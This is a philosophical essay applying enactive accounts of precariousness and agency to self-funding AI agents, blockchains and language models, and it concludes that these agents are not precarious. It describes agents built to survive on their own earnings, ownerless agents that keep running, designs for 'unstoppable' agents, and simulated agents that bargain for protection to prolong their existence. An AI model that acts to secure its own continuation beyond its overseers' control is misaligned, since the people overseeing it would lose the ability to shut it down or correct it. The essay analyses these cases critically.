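An animal soon dies if it stops breathing, whereas a shelf company can stay inactive for years and still exist. The philosopher Hans Jonas explored living things' dependence on constant activity in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). An organism keeps its form while its material changes. The human body, for instance, replaces its red blood cells about every four months. An organism is more than the material it consists of until it dies and this exchange stops.

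As Di Paolo (2008) explains in *Extended Life*, Jonas thought an organism has a kind of freedom because it isn't tied to any particular material. This lets it deal with its surroundings according to what they mean for it, approaching food and avoiding poison. Di Paolo calls this "a needful freedom" because the organism has it only as long as it gets food, oxygen and whatever else it is made from.

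Jonas also held that freedom and need grew together in the history of life. An animal can notice food at a distance and go after it, but moving takes a lot of energy and brings new dangers. Di Paolo adds the example of the water boatman, an insect that traps an air bubble with hairs on its abdomen. The bubble refills with oxygen from the water, so the insect can stay underwater for long periods, though at greater risk than if it breathed normally.

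### Di Paolo's definition

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo made the organism's neediness part of his definition of autonomy, in which an autonomous system is an operationally closed network of processes under precarious conditions. He works in the enactive approach, which grew out of Maturana and Varela's work on autopoiesis and treats cognition as something an organism does in dealing with its environment.

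A network has *operational closure* if each process in it depends on at least one other process in the network and is a condition for at least one other. Sunlight affects a plant but isn't part of the plant's network, because the sun doesn't depend on the plant. Taken literally, this definition would count the processes of two bacteria at opposite ends of a dish as a single system. *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition* avoids this by also requiring the processes to form a recognisable unity.

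The processes are *precarious* if they would run down without the network's support "in an otherwise equivalent physical situation". The surroundings must therefore stay the same when the support is removed. A fish's gills, for example, soon die if they are removed from the fish but left in the same water. Their failure in air would not show that they depend on the rest of the fish, because the whole fish fails there too.

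#### A cell membrane and a stone

A simplified model of a cell has only two processes. Chemical reactions inside the cell make fatty molecules for the membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting chemicals close together. Each process depends on the other, so the network is closed.

One can test for precariousness by leaving the cell in the same warm, sugary water and taking away one process at a time. If the membrane bursts, the chemicals drift apart and the reactions stop. If the reactions stop, nothing replaces the membrane's damaged molecules, and the membrane gradually falls apart. Both processes are therefore precarious.

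A stone is not precarious, because if someone splits it and leaves both halves on the same beach, each half will last for ages without the other. The stone persists without doing anything, but according to *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), keeping one's identity in a precarious system must be an activity and "not merely an inert property".

*Reformalizing the notion of autonomy as closure through category theory* (2023) cites a later, stricter definition by Di Paolo and Evan Thompson (2014), under which a precarious system cannot exist if any of the enabling relations between its processes ceases. Read literally, this definition is too strict, because people can live without a spleen. The earlier definition fits this case because it requires only that the spleen would die without the body.

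#### Gliders in the Game of Life

Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, analyse precariousness with a much simpler model, the Game of Life. This is a grid of squares, each on or off. At each step, an on-square stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and an off-square turns on if exactly three are. A *glider* is a pattern of five on-squares that reappears every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. It keeps its shape while the squares that make it up change, much like Jonas's organism.

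Beer and Di Paolo distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. The names fit three ways a cell can fail: its organisation breaks down, one of its processes stops, or it runs out of energy. They argue that the types differ in which aspects of a system are hardwired into its definition and which emerge from its activity. Only the emergent aspects need continual maintenance.

In the Game of Life, a glider emerges from a hardwired update rule. Other on-squares can destroy the glider by getting in its way, but the rule never wears out, and the glider does nothing to maintain it. Di Paolo used this point in 2008 to argue against counting self-sustaining patterns in simulations as precarious. If the rules are among the processes that make up a pattern, some of its processes would continue without it. Whether a glider is precarious depends on whether the rule counts as part of the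 glider or part of its world, as the laws of chemistry are part of a cell's world.

Di Paolo also uses precariousness to argue against functionalism, the view that a mind is defined by what its parts do, not what they are made of. He writes that precariousness is the tendency of any material to stop performing its function, not a function that another material could take over. A functionalist could reply that a program can include decay, with each part failing unless the others repair it. But the programmer would have chosen that decay, and the computer running the program wouldn't depend on the repairs.

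### Fragility, off switches, supplies and survival goals

Precariousness is easy to confuse with several more familiar properties, including fragility. A wine glass is fragile because a small knock can break it, but it isn't precarious, because it can stand in a cupboard for a century without doing anything to stay whole.

Something also isn't precarious just because somebody can switch it off. When someone turns off a radio, its parts stay as they were, and it plays again when they turn it back on.

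Needing supplies doesn't make something precarious either. A watermill stops in a drought, but its wheel and millstones survive, and it starts again when the river rises.

It is less clear whether a candle flame is precarious. *The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons* describes the philosopher Mark Bickhard's account, in which a flame maintains itself because its heat vaporises wax and draws in oxygen, which keeps it hot enough to burn. None of these processes would continue without the others, so a flame arguably meets Di Paolo's definition. *Pregnant Agencies* has a narrower conception, in which organisms are precarious because they must constantly balance producing themselves against keeping themselves distinct from their surroundings. A flame has no membrane to maintain, so it is probably not precarious in this sense.

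A programmer can write survival into a system as a goal. A video-game character might look for food when its energy counter is low and vanish when the counter reaches zero. If the programmer changes the limit to minus fifty, the character survives at zero.

McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2026), in *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology*, call limits on survival *extrinsic* when the modeller imposes them. In one simulation of *E. coli* under antibiotics, for example, a bacterium dies when a hole in its cell wall exceeds a set size. A real bacterium's limits are *intrinsic*. They are the points at which the processes that continually rebuild it can no longer keep going, so nobody can move them by editing a number. McShaffrey and colleagues don't think biologists can yet work out these limits for a real cell. So far, researchers have derived them only for very simple patterns,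 such as the glider in the Game of Life.

### From precariousness to norms

Enactive theorists argue that things can be good or bad for a precarious system because its existence depends on what happens to it. Nothing is good or bad for a stone, which can be split into two stones without either being worse off. Varela's favourite example of a precarious system was bacteria that swim towards higher concentrations of sugar. A complete chemical description of sugar wouldn't describe it as good. But a bacterium exists only as long as its processes continue, and sugar helps to keep them going while some other chemicals stop them. Sugar is therefore good for the bacterium whether or not anyone wants the bacterium to live.

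Di Paolo accepts the conclusion but finds a gap in the argument. A system either produces itself or doesn't, so self-production alone doesn't explain how a living bacterium can be doing better or worse. It also doesn't imply that the bacterium will do anything to improve its situation. A bacterium floating in plenty of sugar could produce itself for a while even if it couldn't respond to a shortage.

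He fills the gap with *adaptivity*, a system's capacity to distinguish changes that bring it closer to the limits of what it can survive from changes that take it away from them, and to counteract the dangerous ones. Suppose a bacterium dies if its energy store falls below 10 units. It has 40 and is losing 5 an hour, so it has six hours left:

$$\frac{40-10}{5} = 6$$

When sugar runs low, an adaptive bacterium responds while it still has energy to spare, for instance by swimming to where there is more. It can fail by swimming the wrong way or too late. A bacterium that isn't adaptive carries on as before and survives only if it is lucky.

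This account of norms requires both precariousness and adaptivity. A candle flame may be precarious, but it does nothing different when the wax runs low, and few people would say that running out of wax is bad for the flame. A thermostat responds when a room gets too cold, but its owner chose the temperature, and the thermostat will survive if the room freezes. A bacterium meets both conditions because it responds to dangers to its own existence.

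A sceptic can still ask why a system's continued existence should be good for it. Enactivists answer that "good for the bacterium" means only that something supports the activity by which the bacterium exists. This reasonably explains why food is good for an organism, but it doesn't imply that anyone else has a reason to feed it.

Many human norms have little to do with staying alive. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) use themselves as an example: they want to write their lines correctly because they identify as philosophers. They attribute such norms to a network of habits that sustain one another and make up a person's identity, much as chemical processes make up a cell. This extension is less secure than the biological case because people who give up philosophy go on living. Only a way of life ends, and it is harder to say exactly when that happens than when an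 organism dies.

### The three conditions of agency

In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed three conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for agency. Barandiaran and Almendros restate them and illustrate each one with a bacterium.

*Individuality* requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings by its own activity, as the bacterium does by producing its own components, including its membrane. *Normativity* requires the system to have norms that come from what it needs to keep existing, such as the bacterium's need for sugar. *Interactional asymmetry* requires the system to be the source of its behaviour by regulating its exchange with the environment according to those norms. The bacterium acts when it swims to the sugar, but not when a current carries it there, even though that is also good for it.

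Precariousness is part of the first two conditions, individuality and norms. A precarious system has to keep maintaining itself as an individual, and its norms concern something it could lose. But precariousness doesn't guarantee interactional asymmetry. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that a nurse's care serves a hospital patient's norms without being the patient's action. When the patient is unconscious, the nurse is the one acting, even though the patient is as precarious as anyone.

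### Why Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are agents

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models such as those behind ChatGPT don't meet the conditions of individuality and normativity, and only partly meet the condition of interactional asymmetry.

A language model doesn't produce or maintain itself, since people build it and keep it running. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard even to say what would count as the individual. It could be the text the model is processing, the operations that transform the text, or the hardware. The hardware works the same way whatever it is processing, and being idle doesn't harm it.

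The model's norms come from outside too. Engineers train it by measuring its errors, and a bad answer doesn't endanger the model. Barandiaran and Almendros also argue that models can often find their mistakes when asked but never notice them otherwise. This is now weak evidence, because newer models trained to reason step by step often correct themselves mid-answer. But the argument about norms doesn't depend on it, since even a spellchecker finds mistakes without being asked, and its survival doesn't depend on correct spelling.

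In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) distinguish whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether its criteria for success come from the system itself. They think language models do neither. Language models' self-correction casts doubt on the first claim but not on the second, which is the one that matters for precariousness.

Barandiaran and Almendros are least firm about interactional asymmetry. A bare language model does nothing until prompted and keeps no memory of the exchange afterwards. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Agent programs give the model similar notes, along with plans and tools, so that its earlier output shapes what it does next. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that this makes the model more of a source of its behaviour. Better memory and longer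 planning could strengthen this, but neither would make the model produce itself or give it norms of its own.

They call language models "interlocutor automata" and compare ChatGPT to a library that talks, but they don't conclude that the models are trivial. An automaton in their sense can carry out a complicated task without supervision, but it isn't autonomous, because it doesn't define its own identity and norms.

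### Accounts that don't require precariousness

Other theories set a much lower bar. Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* quotes the definition in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, which counts anything that can be described as sensing its surroundings and acting on them as an agent, including a thermostat. The philosopher Luciano Floridi requires a capacity to act without outside control, and describes systems like ChatGPT as having agency without intelligence. For some functionalists, agency depends on drawing inferences from representations of the world, as when somebody reads a forecast of rain and takes an umbrella. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that it is hard to deny agency to language models on this view.

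They object that such definitions are too broad, because not every output is an action. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, but being blown towards it by the wind is not. This is a good objection to the textbook definition, but it is weaker against theories that explain actions by a system's goals, since those theories also distinguish reaching from being blown.

Theories of norms differ in the same way. If norms come from a system's goals, a chess program makes a bad move when it gives away its queen for nothing, even though its programmers gave it the goal of winning and losing does it no harm. If norms come from selection history, a heart is supposed to pump blood because pumping helped the ancestors of today's animals survive and reproduce. A heart that can't pump is then defective even if a machine keeps the patient alive. A philosopher who holds either view can agree that a system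 isn't precarious and still think it has norms or is an agent.

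## Whether running out of money makes an artifact precarious

An automaton stops running when it can't pay for its server and its language model. It therefore has to keep finding people who will pay for what it does, much as an animal has to keep finding food. The argument that such an artifact is precarious has four steps:

1. The artifact stops if it can't pay its running costs.
2. Its own activity brings in the money.
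3. Its continued running therefore depends on its own activity.
4. It is therefore precarious.

No published account seems to show an agent with a wallet covering its costs by its own work, but better agents may soon do so. Suppose an agent earns 5 dollars a day by translating menus, spends 4 and has no sponsor. By Di Paolo's definition, this agent is precarious if it consists of processes that support one another and would run down without that support, even if nothing else changed.

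### Bitcoin as a form of life

In *DAOs, Democracy and Governance*, the cryptographer Ralph Merkle (2016) called Bitcoin the first example of a new form of life. He wrote that it lives because it "can pay people to keep it alive", which it does by providing a service people will pay for. He expected it to survive a nuclear war that destroyed half the planet. He thought the only realistic way to kill it was to make its service obsolete. Nobody would then pay for it, and it would "starve to death" because it could no longer pay people to keep it running.

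Bitcoin fits Di Paolo's definition well. Its miners, the people whose computers add blocks to the record, receive new bitcoins and transaction fees. They mine only while bitcoins are worth something, which in turn depends on miners maintaining the record. If the price fell to nothing, the miners would switch off their machines, nobody could move any bitcoins, and there would be no reason for the price to recover.

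Bitcoin can adjust when it loses miners. Every 2,016 blocks, or about every two weeks, the software resets the difficulty of mining so that a block takes ten minutes on average. If half the miners leave, blocks take twenty minutes until the next reset makes mining cheaper for those who remain. But if nine out of ten left at once, blocks would take 100 minutes, and the remaining miners might give up before the next reset, which could be twenty weeks away.

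However, most of the processes that support one another in Bitcoin are things people do, such as trading bitcoins and paying electricity bills. Bitcoin may be precarious in the way a language is, without being an organism. A language lasts only as long as people speak it, and they speak it because others do.

Merkle's case also doesn't apply to the menu translator. Bitcoin pays its miners in a currency it issues, whereas the translator has to earn money issued by others and spend it on services that would exist without the translator. The Spore.fun agents were a little closer to Bitcoin because they issued their own tokens, but Solana's computers recorded who held those tokens whether or not the agents were running.

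Abramov, Bebell and Mojzsis (2021) argue that blockchain systems respond to their environment, grow, replicate and regulate themselves, which is enough to meet some definitions of life. They also describe a self-sustaining "organism" spread over many computers, which would be operationally closed and meet all the basic criteria for life. But this organism is a conceptual model that depends on future AI, so it doesn't show whether any existing artifact is precarious.

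### Blockchains as a habitat

In *Composable Life*, Hu and Fangting (2025) treat the blockchain as a kind of "nature" in which artificial organisms could arise. Their project combines a science-fiction story, a virtual-reality piece and research on blockchains. In the future they imagine, most people own AI agents that earn money for them on a blockchain. An agent can operate as long as its wallet has funds for transaction fees. They call this "on-chain metabolism".

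Some owners then die or lose control of their wallets, and their agents keep running without them. In Summer of Protocols' *Composable Life*, a timeline from the same project, a small portion of these orphaned wallets earn enough to cover their fees. Hu and Fangting also wrote a standard requiring a human owner or a community to be in charge of every agent. They proposed it to Ethereum's developers as a kind of performance art, and they regard it as a futile attempt to stop ownerless agents from appearing.

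The timeline lists lost private keys among the ways an agent could become independent. But if an owner loses the only copy of a key, the agent can't spend the money either. It would need its own copy, or a smart contract would have to hold the funds.

The word "metabolism" also describes fee payments only loosely. An animal's metabolism breaks down food and uses it to rebuild the body, whereas an agent's code does not need rebuilding.

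### Stopping and running down

When the menu translator's balance reaches zero, the host switches off its server. The code, the private key and the translator's notes are still there if the host keeps the disk. A month later, somebody could deposit 20 dollars, and the translator would start translating menus again. Food can't revive an animal that has starved to death, because its organs have broken down.

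An ordinary vending machine would also count as precarious under the four-step argument. Suppose the firm that owns it scraps any machine that loses money for a year. The machine stays on its platform only if it sells enough crisps, so its continued existence depends on its own activity. But if the firm forgot about the machine, it could stand there for years without selling anything, because a lack of sales doesn't make any part of it break down.

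The translator's position is similar. If the host's billing system failed, the translator would keep running without paying. A fish's gills, by contrast, die without the rest of the fish even if nobody does anything to them.

#### Bacterial spores

A defender of the argument can reply that living things also stop and restart. Some starving bacteria form spores, which can survive for decades with almost no metabolism and start growing again when food returns. If a bacterium can be precarious despite this, the fact that the translator can be restarted doesn't prove that the translator isn't precarious.

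This is a good reply to the objection about restarting, but it doesn't show that the translator is precarious. A dormant spore is more like a stone. The bacterium counts as precarious because of its active phase, when its membrane falls apart unless the bacterium keeps repairing it. Someone who thinks a running agent is precarious must likewise name a part that would deteriorate without the agent's activity.

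The agent's working memory is one candidate for a precarious part. An ordinary memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the hardware has to restore the charges many times a second, and the data vanishes soon after the power goes off. But the hardware restores the charges for every program, even one that does nothing, so the translator contributes only by paying the bill.

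#### Deleting the only key

An agent can also suffer a loss that no deposit would reverse. Suppose the only copy of the translator's private key is in a trusted execution environment, and the host wipes any machine whose rent is a week overdue. If the translator fell that far behind, it would permanently lose the key and access to any assets at the key's address.

A permanent loss makes running out of money more like death, but it isn't enough to make an artifact precarious. Breaking a wine glass is permanent too, but a wine glass isn't precarious, because it lasts if left alone. The key would also have lasted if the host had left the machine alone.

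### Limits that somebody chose

In some artifacts, the limit is a number in a program. Suzuki's agent stops at a balance he chose, and he acknowledges that a halting rule imposed from outside doesn't give the agent norms of its own. To have its own norms, the agent would have to produce the organisation whose survival sets them. He calls the question of whether paying fees could ever become such a norm "the next frontier in the ontology of artificial life".

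Server rent seems less arbitrary, because somebody has to pay for the building, processors and electricity, and no programmer can remove these costs by editing a number. This is a fair reply to the claim that financial limits are invented.

However, the real costs limit the data centre much more than they limit any one customer. Suppose the translator pays 80 cents a day for a small server that draws 20 watts. The server uses 0.48 kilowatt-hours a day, which cost about 7 cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The data centre could give the translator free electricity for a year for about 26 dollars. It would have to close if all its customers stopped paying, but if only the translator stopped, the data centre could choose whether to keep running it.

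The host could also offer credit. With an overdraft of 50 dollars, the translator would keep running at a balance of minus 30 dollars, like the video-game character whose programmer moved the limit. A bacterium can live on its reserves, but once they are gone, no agreement can keep it alive on an energy debt.

### An agent built to be mortal

In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) tried to engineer precariousness. They call an artifact precarious if it regulates the conditions of its own continued organisation, integrity or capacity. These conditions must be able to deteriorate, depend partly on what the artifact does, and affect its later behaviour. Chen and Chen find such precariousness in several earlier simulations, including one where agents lose power every turn and shut down permanently when it runs out.

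Their own simulated agent starts with 350 points of health, which can only fall. In each encounter, a partner makes a polite or a businesslike request. The agent decides whether to answer and whether to ask for protection, either by appealing to its vulnerability or by proposing an exchange. Answering and ageing both reduce its health, but if the partner agrees to protect it, the agent doesn't age during that encounter. The agent learns which approach works with which partner and chooses the action that seems likely to keep it alive longest.

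Chen and Chen saved the state of each of 400 agents after up to 60 encounters, then continued each agent from that state under three sets of rules. In the first version, damage accumulated until the agent died. In the second, the program restored the agent's health before every new encounter. In the third, the agent's health never changed. Agents in the second and third versions pursued an external score instead of a longer life.

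In all three versions, the right kind of request made a partner about 30 percentage points more likely to protect the agent. This left the agent healthier at the start of the next encounter only when damage accumulated. That result follows from the set-up, since a gain in health can't carry over if the program resets health every time.

The mortal agents survived about one encounter longer, out of a possible 40, when they used what they had learned about wording and partners than when they ignored those differences. Being close to death had only a small effect on their choices. Between good and very poor health, their choices changed by about 0.016 more than the other agents' choices did, on a scale from 0 to 1.

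Chen and Chen call death irreversible in the mortal version because no reset follows it. But they ran each saved agent six times, under two decision policies for each set of rules. Death was therefore final only within a run, and a researcher could undo it by starting another copy from the saved state.

An automaton that adjusts its spending as its balance falls would probably meet Chen and Chen's definition if nobody could restart it, but it might not meet Di Paolo's. Chen and Chen write that self-production, organisational closure and norms generated by the system itself would be a different, stronger achievement than the one they tested. Their definition is useful for studying how lasting damage affects behaviour, but a system can meet it even if a designer built in the decay.

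### Buying parts instead of making them

The translator's activities form a loop. It can translate only while the server runs, it earns money only by translating, and the host keeps the server running only if the translator pays. If running, earning and paying count as separate processes, each depends on another in the loop and enables another. This is the best argument that a self-funding agent has operational closure.

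Most of what the translator needs comes from outside this loop, though. Companies make its processor, electricity and language model for millions of customers and would go on making them without it. A defender can answer that animals don't make their own food and plants don't make sunlight, so depending on suppliers doesn't by itself mean that an agent lacks closure.

The important difference between a cow and the translation agent is that the cow builds its own body from its supplies. It turns grass into muscle, and into enzymes that help it digest more grass. The agent buys computing ready-made and uses it to translate menus. An agent can make some of its own parts, as an automaton does when it edits its code or writes notes for later, but these parts don't decay if the agent stops working on them. Its disks and processors do wear out, but the host's technicians replace them.

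A better candidate for a precarious artifact would be a robot that earned money and bought steel to make replacements for its worn gears, because it would have to keep working to maintain some of its own parts.

Hu and Rong write that the Spore.fun agents completed "a closed energetic circuit" by paying for their computing from their token treasuries. But the money came from traders and went to Phala Network, just as a shop's money comes from regular customers and goes to a landlord. Neither the traders nor Phala depended on the agents for their existence.

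Masumori and colleagues hope to develop a protocol, or even a blockchain, for artificial agents, along with services that would let the agents form an economy. If some agents ran the power stations and chip factories that others relied on, the suppliers would be inside the network too, and the economy might be operationally closed. But a single agent in it wouldn't necessarily be precarious in its own right, just as a closed national economy wouldn't make each of its shops an organism.

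### Sponsors, pets and hospital patients

Existing artifacts have had help from people, so it is doubtful that they continue because of their own activity. Sigil Wen paid for many automatons' computing, developers rescued the Spore.fun agents from trading bots, and De Filippi repairs her Plantoids herself. Suzuki warns that a third party could also keep a harmful agent running by adding money to its account.

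A defender can reply that help from others doesn't make a living thing less precarious. A pet dog doesn't earn its food and an unconscious patient can't swallow, but both would still die if their internal processes stopped supporting one another.

The reply is right about the dog, but it weakens the case for the agent. The owner can find the dog's food but can't do the work of its cells. Even if a machine temporarily replaces the heart and lungs in an emergency, the rest of the body still has to maintain itself. But a sponsor who pays the translator's 4 dollars a day takes over everything the translator contributed to its own upkeep. The server would run just as well if the translator stopped translating.

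Earning money is thus comparable to looking for food, whereas precariousness in Di Paolo's sense concerns what the body does all the time. An animal that no longer had to forage would still have a metabolism, but it is hard to find anything comparable in an agent that no longer has to earn.

Large reserves, like a sponsor, let an agent keep running without earning. The original Spore.fun agent may have had enough money for several years' rent. A hibernating bear also lives on reserves, but its cells keep burning fat and repairing themselves the whole time.

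### What a language model has to lose

If the menu translator runs out of money, the language model that generated its words is unaffected and continues to serve other customers. According to Hu and Rong, all the Spore.fun agents used the same model, and only an agent's memory could change directly in response to what happened around it. Thirteen of the agents died without any effect on the model.

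One reply is that the individual at stake is the agent rather than the model it calls. The model can outlast any one agent, as a shared language outlasts any one speaker. The agent might consist of its memories, its wallet and the program that keeps calling the model. Suzuki suggests something similar for future agents that use language. He would base an agent's identity on a signed record of its prompts and memories, which could continue even if a different model produced each new entry.

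Treating the agent's signed record on a blockchain, rather than its model, as the individual would give the agent a clearer identity, but not a precarious one. Bankruptcy doesn't affect the model, and the record lasts whether or not the agent adds to it.

The agents' apparent will to survive doesn't help the argument much either. Hu and Rong write that Spore.fun's agents had no fear of death in a human or biological sense and that their drive to survive came from their programmed life cycle. An empty treasury signaled failure and could end an agent or lead to a change in the system's rules. In one of Hu and Rong's examples, the change was protection against trading bots, and the developers wrote it.

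### Code that lasts without effort

Designers of self-funding agents often want an agent that survives on what it earns and code that nobody can delete. These goals conflict because the more reliably a blockchain preserves an agent's code for free, the less the code's survival depends on the agent's earnings.

*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) describes an agent designed to outlive the person it acts for. It would buy computing from networks that don't require an account and keep its records on a blockchain, where no single party can erase them. The paper describes such an agent as "at once autonomous, unstoppable and unforgetting", but acknowledges that infrastructure built to last needs maintenance. Other people would do most of that maintenance, and the agent would pay for only a tiny part of it.

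The code and savings of Masumori and colleagues' contracts stay on the blockchain without further payment, so running out of money can't end them, and they don't have to do anything to continue. Bitcoin is somewhat more precarious. Merkle calls it unstoppable because no attacker can easily switch off all the computers that run it, but it still depends on people continuing to use and mine it.

Hu and Fangting's story deals with the same conflict. Its main character, Zoe, is an AI that lives on a blockchain with infinite time and memory. Zoe is lonely in a world made of fragments of human memories, and discovers a way to commit suicide that may be beyond the mathematics of the time. For Hu and Fangting, this death affirms that life is by nature limited, and it leads people to recognise an AI on a blockchain as alive for the first time.

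On the paper's account of metabolism, Zoe should have an easier way out, which is to give away all its money and stop operating. Presumably this wouldn't count as suicide, because Zoe's data would remain on the blockchain and anyone could revive it with a deposit. If so, running out of money isn't death even in the story.

A blockchain could remove part of the conflict by charging for storage and deleting any agent that didn't pay. The agent would then need income to keep its code, and deletion could be permanent. But the network would have to delete the code, since it wouldn't decay by itself.

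### Legal title is a separate matter

Whether an artifact owns itself doesn't determine how soon it will run out of money. Suppose a company with no members holds a million dollars, earns nothing and pays 300 dollars a year in fees. Its money would last more than 3,000 years. An automaton that belongs to its creator may have 7 dollars left and costs of 4 dollars a day, which is enough for less than two days.

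Outland's *Five Views of the Metaverse* suggests that smart contracts could make a self-owning digital artwork possible, because they can control how people collect, sell or exhibit a work. Such a contract could give the artwork some control over what happens to it, but wouldn't settle who legally owns it. Neither control nor legal ownership would make the artwork precarious, just as freeing a pet dog doesn't change how its cells work.

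Legal ownership can affect who rescues an artifact that runs out of money. An owner has a reason to pay an agent's overdue rent if the agent might become profitable again, and has the right to shut it down. An ownerless company may have nobody who would do either. Its software could therefore be more likely to stop permanently, but its parts would be no more likely to deteriorate on their own.

### Six artifacts and five tests

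The table shows whether each artifact has real running costs and its own income, whether it permanently loses something when the money runs out, whether any of its parts run down unless it stays active, and whether it changes its behaviour as it gets close to running out of money. "Unknown" means that no published account answers the question.

| Artifact | Real cost | Own income | Irreversible loss | Parts that run down without its activity | Behaviour that responds to the limit |
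|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plantoid | Yes, but other people pay for power and repairs | Gifts and royalties; total unknown | No, it only fails to reproduce | No; motors wear out, but it doesn't maintain them | No |
| Contract by Masumori and colleagues | Only for copying, and in valueless test money | Picture sales by design; real income unknown | No | No | No; it only checks whether it can afford a copy |
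| Suzuki's agent | Yes, but the operator pays it; the agent's own charge is artificial | None | No, anyone can refill the account | No | No |
| Automaton | Yes | Unknown | Unknown; depends on backups and what the host deletes | None known | Yes; it cuts costs and looks for revenue |
| Spore.fun agents | Yes | Token sales; whether they covered costs is unknown | Programmed self-destruction; whether backups existed is unknown | None known | Unknown |
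| Truth Terminal | Yes | Mostly gifts of tokens | Unlikely, since Ayrey also has the keys | None known | Unknown |

The Spore.fun agents posted constantly to attract buyers, but it is unclear whether any of them posted differently or spent less as its treasury shrank. An agent that advertises its token regardless of how much money it has isn't responding to a shortage, even if the advertising keeps it solvent. Truth Terminal is even harder to judge, because Ayrey chose which of its posts to publish.

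Automaton responds most clearly to the limit, switching to a cheaper model before its money runs out, much as a bacterium swims towards more sugar while it still has energy to spare. This resembles what Di Paolo calls adaptivity. But adaptivity gives a system norms of its own only if the system is also precarious, and no known part of an automaton deteriorates when the automaton stops acting. Without such a part, it is closer to a thermostat that regulates its own heating costs.

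A year of accounts from one automaton could settle whether it covers its costs, and the host's deletion policy could show whether it permanently loses anything when its balance reaches zero. Neither would show whether it has parts that decay unless its own activity maintains them. To test that, someone would have to keep the server running and pay all the bills, stop the automaton's own activity, and check whether anything decayed.
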